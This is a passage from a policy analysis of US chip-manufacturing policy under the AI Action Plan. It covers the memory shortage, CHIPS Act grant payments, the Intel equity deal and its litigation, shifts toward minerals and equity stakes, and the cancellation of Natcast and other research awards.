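SIA and CIRAT were right that a fab's security depends on its suppliers. According to the letter, supplies of chemicals, gases and other materials are strained. But both groups had mostly prepared for a hostile government or a blocked sea route, and this shortage came from too many buyers. Friendly suppliers are good protection against an embargo, but they can still run out. Most DRAM, the main type of memory, already came from an ally, since South Korean companies make more than 70 percent of the world's supply.

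For now, SIA's fear that fabs would lack customers looks less urgent for memory. It may still prove right, because memory has always gone through booms and busts, and fabs started during a shortage may open after it ends. In its comment to OSTP, SIA identified high-bandwidth memory as an essential part of an accelerator but proposed nothing specifically for memory fabs.

The shortage also strengthens the case against a broad tariff in the short term. A tariff on memory would raise prices further while companies waited years for new American plants. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory and aims to begin mass production in the second half of 2029, but the memory chips will still have to come from a fab elsewhere.

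## What the AI Action Plan said about chip manufacturing, and what was done

The White House gave chip manufacturing fewer than 150 words in the Plan, under the heading "Restore American Semiconductor Manufacturing". It used about half of them to argue that the country needs a bigger chip industry to create jobs, keep the United States ahead in technology and protect supply chains from foreign rivals. The rest are two recommended policy actions.

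The AI Action Plan recommends that the CHIPS Program Office "continue focusing" on a strong return for taxpayers and on removing "all extraneous policy requirements" from the factory projects it funds. It also recommends that federal agencies streamline regulations that slow chip manufacturing, and that the Commerce Department review its chip grants and research programs to make sure they speed up the use of AI tools in chipmaking.

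The section has no budget, production target or deadline. It doesn't define "extraneous," so an official could apply the word to a childcare requirement or an apprenticeship program. "Return" could likewise mean more American-made chips, a share of company profits, or stock, which the Plan never mentions. The word "continue" suggests that the office was already doing what the White House recommended.

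### Permits and exports

The Plan's section on faster permits also names fabs in its title, beside data centers and energy projects, but its specific steps are for data centers. The White House wanted to exempt routine data center work from environmental review and to find federal land for data centers and their power plants. It also suggested a nationwide permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which governs the filling of wetlands. Because that permit would cover only data centers, it would not have helped Micron with the wetlands at its New York site.

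Chipmakers could still benefit from a general promise to cut regulation under the clean air, clean water and toxic waste laws. The IAPP says the Plan went beyond the comments by promising faster permits for chip factories, but the evidence for this is mostly a title and some general wording.

On exports, the White House asked agencies to explore using location features in advanced AI chips to check that they are not in "countries of concern". The Commerce Department would also work with intelligence officials to find out where buyers divert chips. The White House also asked for new controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies restrict the major machines but leave many of their parts unrestricted.

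### The proposals and the Plan

The table compares the main chip proposals with the Plan. A match does not show that a comment caused the wording, because OSTP could reuse comments without credit and the administration may already have had the same idea.

| Proposal | What the Plan contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Drop grant conditions unrelated to security (SIA) | Remove "all extraneous policy requirements" | Adopted |
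| Enforce export controls more strictly (Institute for Progress, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | Location checks and more monitoring abroad | Adopted |
| Finish and pay CHIPS Act awards (SIA) | The program continues, with no instruction on payment | Partly adopted |
| Continue chip research, including the NSTC (SIA) | A review of research programs, with no mention of the center | Partly adopted |
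| Speed up permits (various commenters) | Specific steps for data centers, general ones for fabs | Partly adopted |
| Expand apprenticeships (SIA) | More apprenticeships in AI infrastructure jobs, such as electrician | Partly adopted |
| Give larger incentives for new fabs (CIRAT) | Nothing | Absent |
| Extend and widen the Section 48D credit (SIA) | Nothing | Absent |
| Make skilled immigration easier (SIA, Institute for Progress) | Nothing | Absent |
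| Find new sources of minerals and chemicals (SIA) | Nothing | Absent |
| Put "strategic tariffs" on chips (various commenters) | Nothing | Absent |

The letters "NSTC" do appear in the Plan, but there they stand for the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body.

The Plan gives tasks to federal agencies, and much of what it leaves out would need Congress, which sets tax credits, grant budgets and the number of green cards. Congress had also raised the Section 48D credit earlier that month. These reasons don't explain why minerals and tariffs are missing, because the administration could pursue both without new laws, and later did.

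### Who got the money

According to GAO's August 2026 report, the Commerce Department had awarded money to 49 projects at 24 companies by 15 July 2026, up from 40 projects at 19 companies a year earlier. It had committed about 89 percent of the $35.5 billion available for such projects.

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent, of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded. Intel had received its entire award of $7.865 billion. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of the $23.3 billion they had won.

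Commerce pays the other companies as they complete milestones, many of which are still years away, so that gap does not mean it was slow to pay them. Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all before the contractual deadlines. Another 125 milestones were in progress. Nine of those were behind schedule, but none had passed its deadline. Intel received all its money early because Commerce had stopped holding it to milestones.

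### How the Intel deal worked

Intel's award covered six projects, and by August 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion. That month Commerce amended the contract, replacing every required milestone Intel had not yet reached with a single test of completion, which was whether Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the same amount as the award. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considered all six projects complete on the day of the amendment. Intel no longer has to report progress on the removed milestones.

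Intel announced on 22 August 2025, a month after the White House published the Plan, that the government would get 9.9 percent of the company by buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. The government would pay with the remaining $5.7 billion of the grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate program to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies. It had already promised Intel both sums, and Intel still has to do the Secure Enclave work.

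The shares give the government little control. It has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. For five years it can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes the chips, falls below 51 percent. Commerce also gave up its rights to reclaim the first $2.2 billion and to share in the resulting profits.

Under the old contract, Intel had to build its fabs to earn the remaining $5.7 billion. Intel now has the money, and the government holds shares whose value depends on much more than whether Intel finishes the fabs. SIA had asked Commerce to pay companies on the terms of their final awards. Intel was paid sooner than those terms required, but it had to give the government a tenth of the company.

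Commerce has offered different companies different terms. GlobalFoundries, another American chipmaker, will receive a $375 million research award only as it reaches milestones over five years, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026).

### Is it good for the government to own chip companies?

In a CNBC interview days before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the public should get "an equity stake for our money", according to Fortune (2025). Wolf Street, a finance blog, argued that taxpayers would be far better off with shares than with a grant if Intel did well, and no worse off if it failed and the shares became worthless.

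That holds for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, at least if Commerce could not have recovered it from a failed company. It's less convincing for the rest, because the government could have kept the $5.7 billion under the old contract if Intel never reached its milestones.

So far the investment has done well on paper. GAO valued the shares at $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026, five times what the government paid. Their value has varied widely, though. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at about $61 billion at the June peak and $24 billion in early November. Even at the November value, the gain is about $15 billion, but the government would have to sell the shares to collect it, and selling a tenth of Intel would probably lower the price.

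Critics worry more about how government ownership affects other companies and Intel's other shareholders. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could treat Intel's competitors worse on contracts, tariffs and permits. Investors might also choose Intel over better-run companies because the government backs it. Semafor pointed out that the government's promise to vote with the board makes it harder for other shareholders to remove directors they think are doing badly.

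Court documents from a lawsuit over the deal give some support to the first of these worries. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, which WIRED first reported. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. If officials can help Intel find customers, they can presumably steer those customers away from its competitors.

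Intel's directors recorded that the terms were not attractive as they stood, and approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026, calling the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December.

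Congress may also examine the government's stakes. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that market strategists expected more scrutiny of them if Democrats won either house in the midterm elections, and Democrats won both. Any inquiry would first have to establish basic facts, because GAO withheld the terms of several smaller stakes as proprietary information. According to Fortune (2026), the most complete public list of the government's holdings comes from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations.

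### Old conditions and a new one

Commerce removed some requirements, as the Plan recommended, most clearly the childcare terms in some contracts. But the Plan could not change the worker and community commitments that the law requires.

Commerce reopened one of its two calls for factory projects in October 2025, and it still scores applicants to that call on workforce and community investment. The criteria GAO lists for the reopened call also include whether a project needs public money to be viable in the United States. Unlike the older call's criteria, they do not mention disadvantaged suppliers.

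When setting the size of a grant, Commerce also began to consider how much equity the company would offer. USA Rare Earth gave the government $277 million in shares for a grant of the same size. It also gave about $302 million in warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) for a $1.3 billion loan.

A grant given in exchange for shares of equal value is close to an ordinary sale of stock. It can help a company that struggles to find investors, but it does little to close the cost gap that SIA gave as the reason for subsidies, because the company gives up as much value as it receives. Treating childcare as an extraneous condition and equity as an essential one is a choice about what the public should get in return for the grant.

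### Minerals and magnets

The nine factory projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 would not make AI accelerators. Seven are for minerals, metals or magnets:

| Company | Grant | Project |
|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million | Mining and processing in Texas, metals and magnets in Oklahoma and South Carolina |
| Bosch | $225 million | Silicon-carbide power chips in California |
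| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Refinery for several critical minerals in Tennessee |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Magnets in North Carolina |
| Powerex | $3 million | Packaging of power chips in Pennsylvania |

About 70 percent of the $765 million in new grants therefore went to projects addressing the kind of supply problem that SIA had raised and the White House left out of the Plan's chip section. The refinery fits SIA's concern best, because SIA had identified refining, rather than mining, as the bottleneck.

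Commerce has also changed what some existing awards pay for. In October 2026 it let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955 million of its award to plants in New York and Vermont, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*. The plants will make parts for data centers and communications networks, including chips that send data as light. The total award did not grow, but GlobalFoundries agreed to raise its own investment in the plants to $5 billion.

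### The canceled research awards

The Plan called for Commerce to review its research programs. The department went much further and canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research, according to GAO. GAO also found that Commerce had spent about $507 million of the $11 billion, most of it on research inside the government.

Nearly all of the canceled money, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the NSTC. In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void. The Justice Department had concluded that Commerce broke the law by creating Natcast, because an agency may not set up a corporation to do its work unless Congress specifically allows it. Justice Department lawyers had earlier told Commerce that the arrangement was legal.

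Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September. It had signed up 200 companies and universities as members and chosen a New York nonprofit to run an $825 million center for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing method for the most advanced chips. GAO puts the loss at two years or more of planning time and $64.1 million in closing costs.

In April 2026 Commerce issued a new charter under which it will run the NSTC itself. The Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation are supposed to be members, but in May Commerce officials told GAO that Commerce had not yet worked with any of the three. The law requires a committee of outside experts on chip research, but Commerce let it lapse. SIA had wanted industry to set the research agenda, but for now companies have fewer formal ways to influence it.

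One cancellation is hard to reconcile with the Plan. In December 2025, Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute on digital twins, telling GAO that it did not match the administration's priorities. Digital twins are virtual copies of a production line that use live data to improve the real one. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which ran the institute, said the technology can cut development and manufacturing costs by more than 35 percent. A digital twin doesn't have to use AI, but it is close to the "advanced AI tools" that the White House wanted in chip factories.

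Advanced packaging, which every AI accelerator needs, also lost funding. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It canceled one award in April 2026. Another recipient completed milestones from May 2025 to February 2026 without being paid for them, then stopped work. In July 2026 officials were still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards.

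GAO asked Commerce to produce plans and timelines within a year for the NSTC, the packaging program and the expert committee. The department agreed.

### What replaced them

Commerce opened a new call for research proposals in September 2025, particularly in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Companies may have to give the government equity or some other return. By June 2026 the department had made three research awards totaling $900 million. The largest, $500 million for SandboxAQ to develop new chipmaking materials with AI, comes closest to what the Plan asked for. GAO noted that Commerce had not explained how any of the three fits the research programs required by law.

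Money for AI hardware came later and is less certain. On 29 July 2026, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies totaling $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million to put optical connections next to AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging. Each proposed award still needed further checks before becoming final.

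Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomed this as a better use of public money than copying Taiwan's fabs. He argued that the United States will never make everything itself and should fund the few technologies that are bottlenecks for AI computing. That is reasonable, and memory and packaging are obvious gaps. But research on a new kind of memory won't produce chips in quantity for years, and someone will still have to build the fab. Cytera also praised the funding for avoiding "permanent state ownership", although Commerce will take a minority stake in each of the seven companies.

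Most of the research awards that Commerce announced as final that autumn were for quantum computing, a different technology from the chips that run today's AI models. Five companies won up to $775 million in September, according to Hsiao's *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (2026). In November Commerce added up to $100 million for Atom Computing (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and up to $38 million for Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). Between the September and November awards, four companies won up to $389 million for research on power chips and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). With the earlier $900 million, these awards total about $2.2 billion, less than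 a third of what Commerce had canceled.
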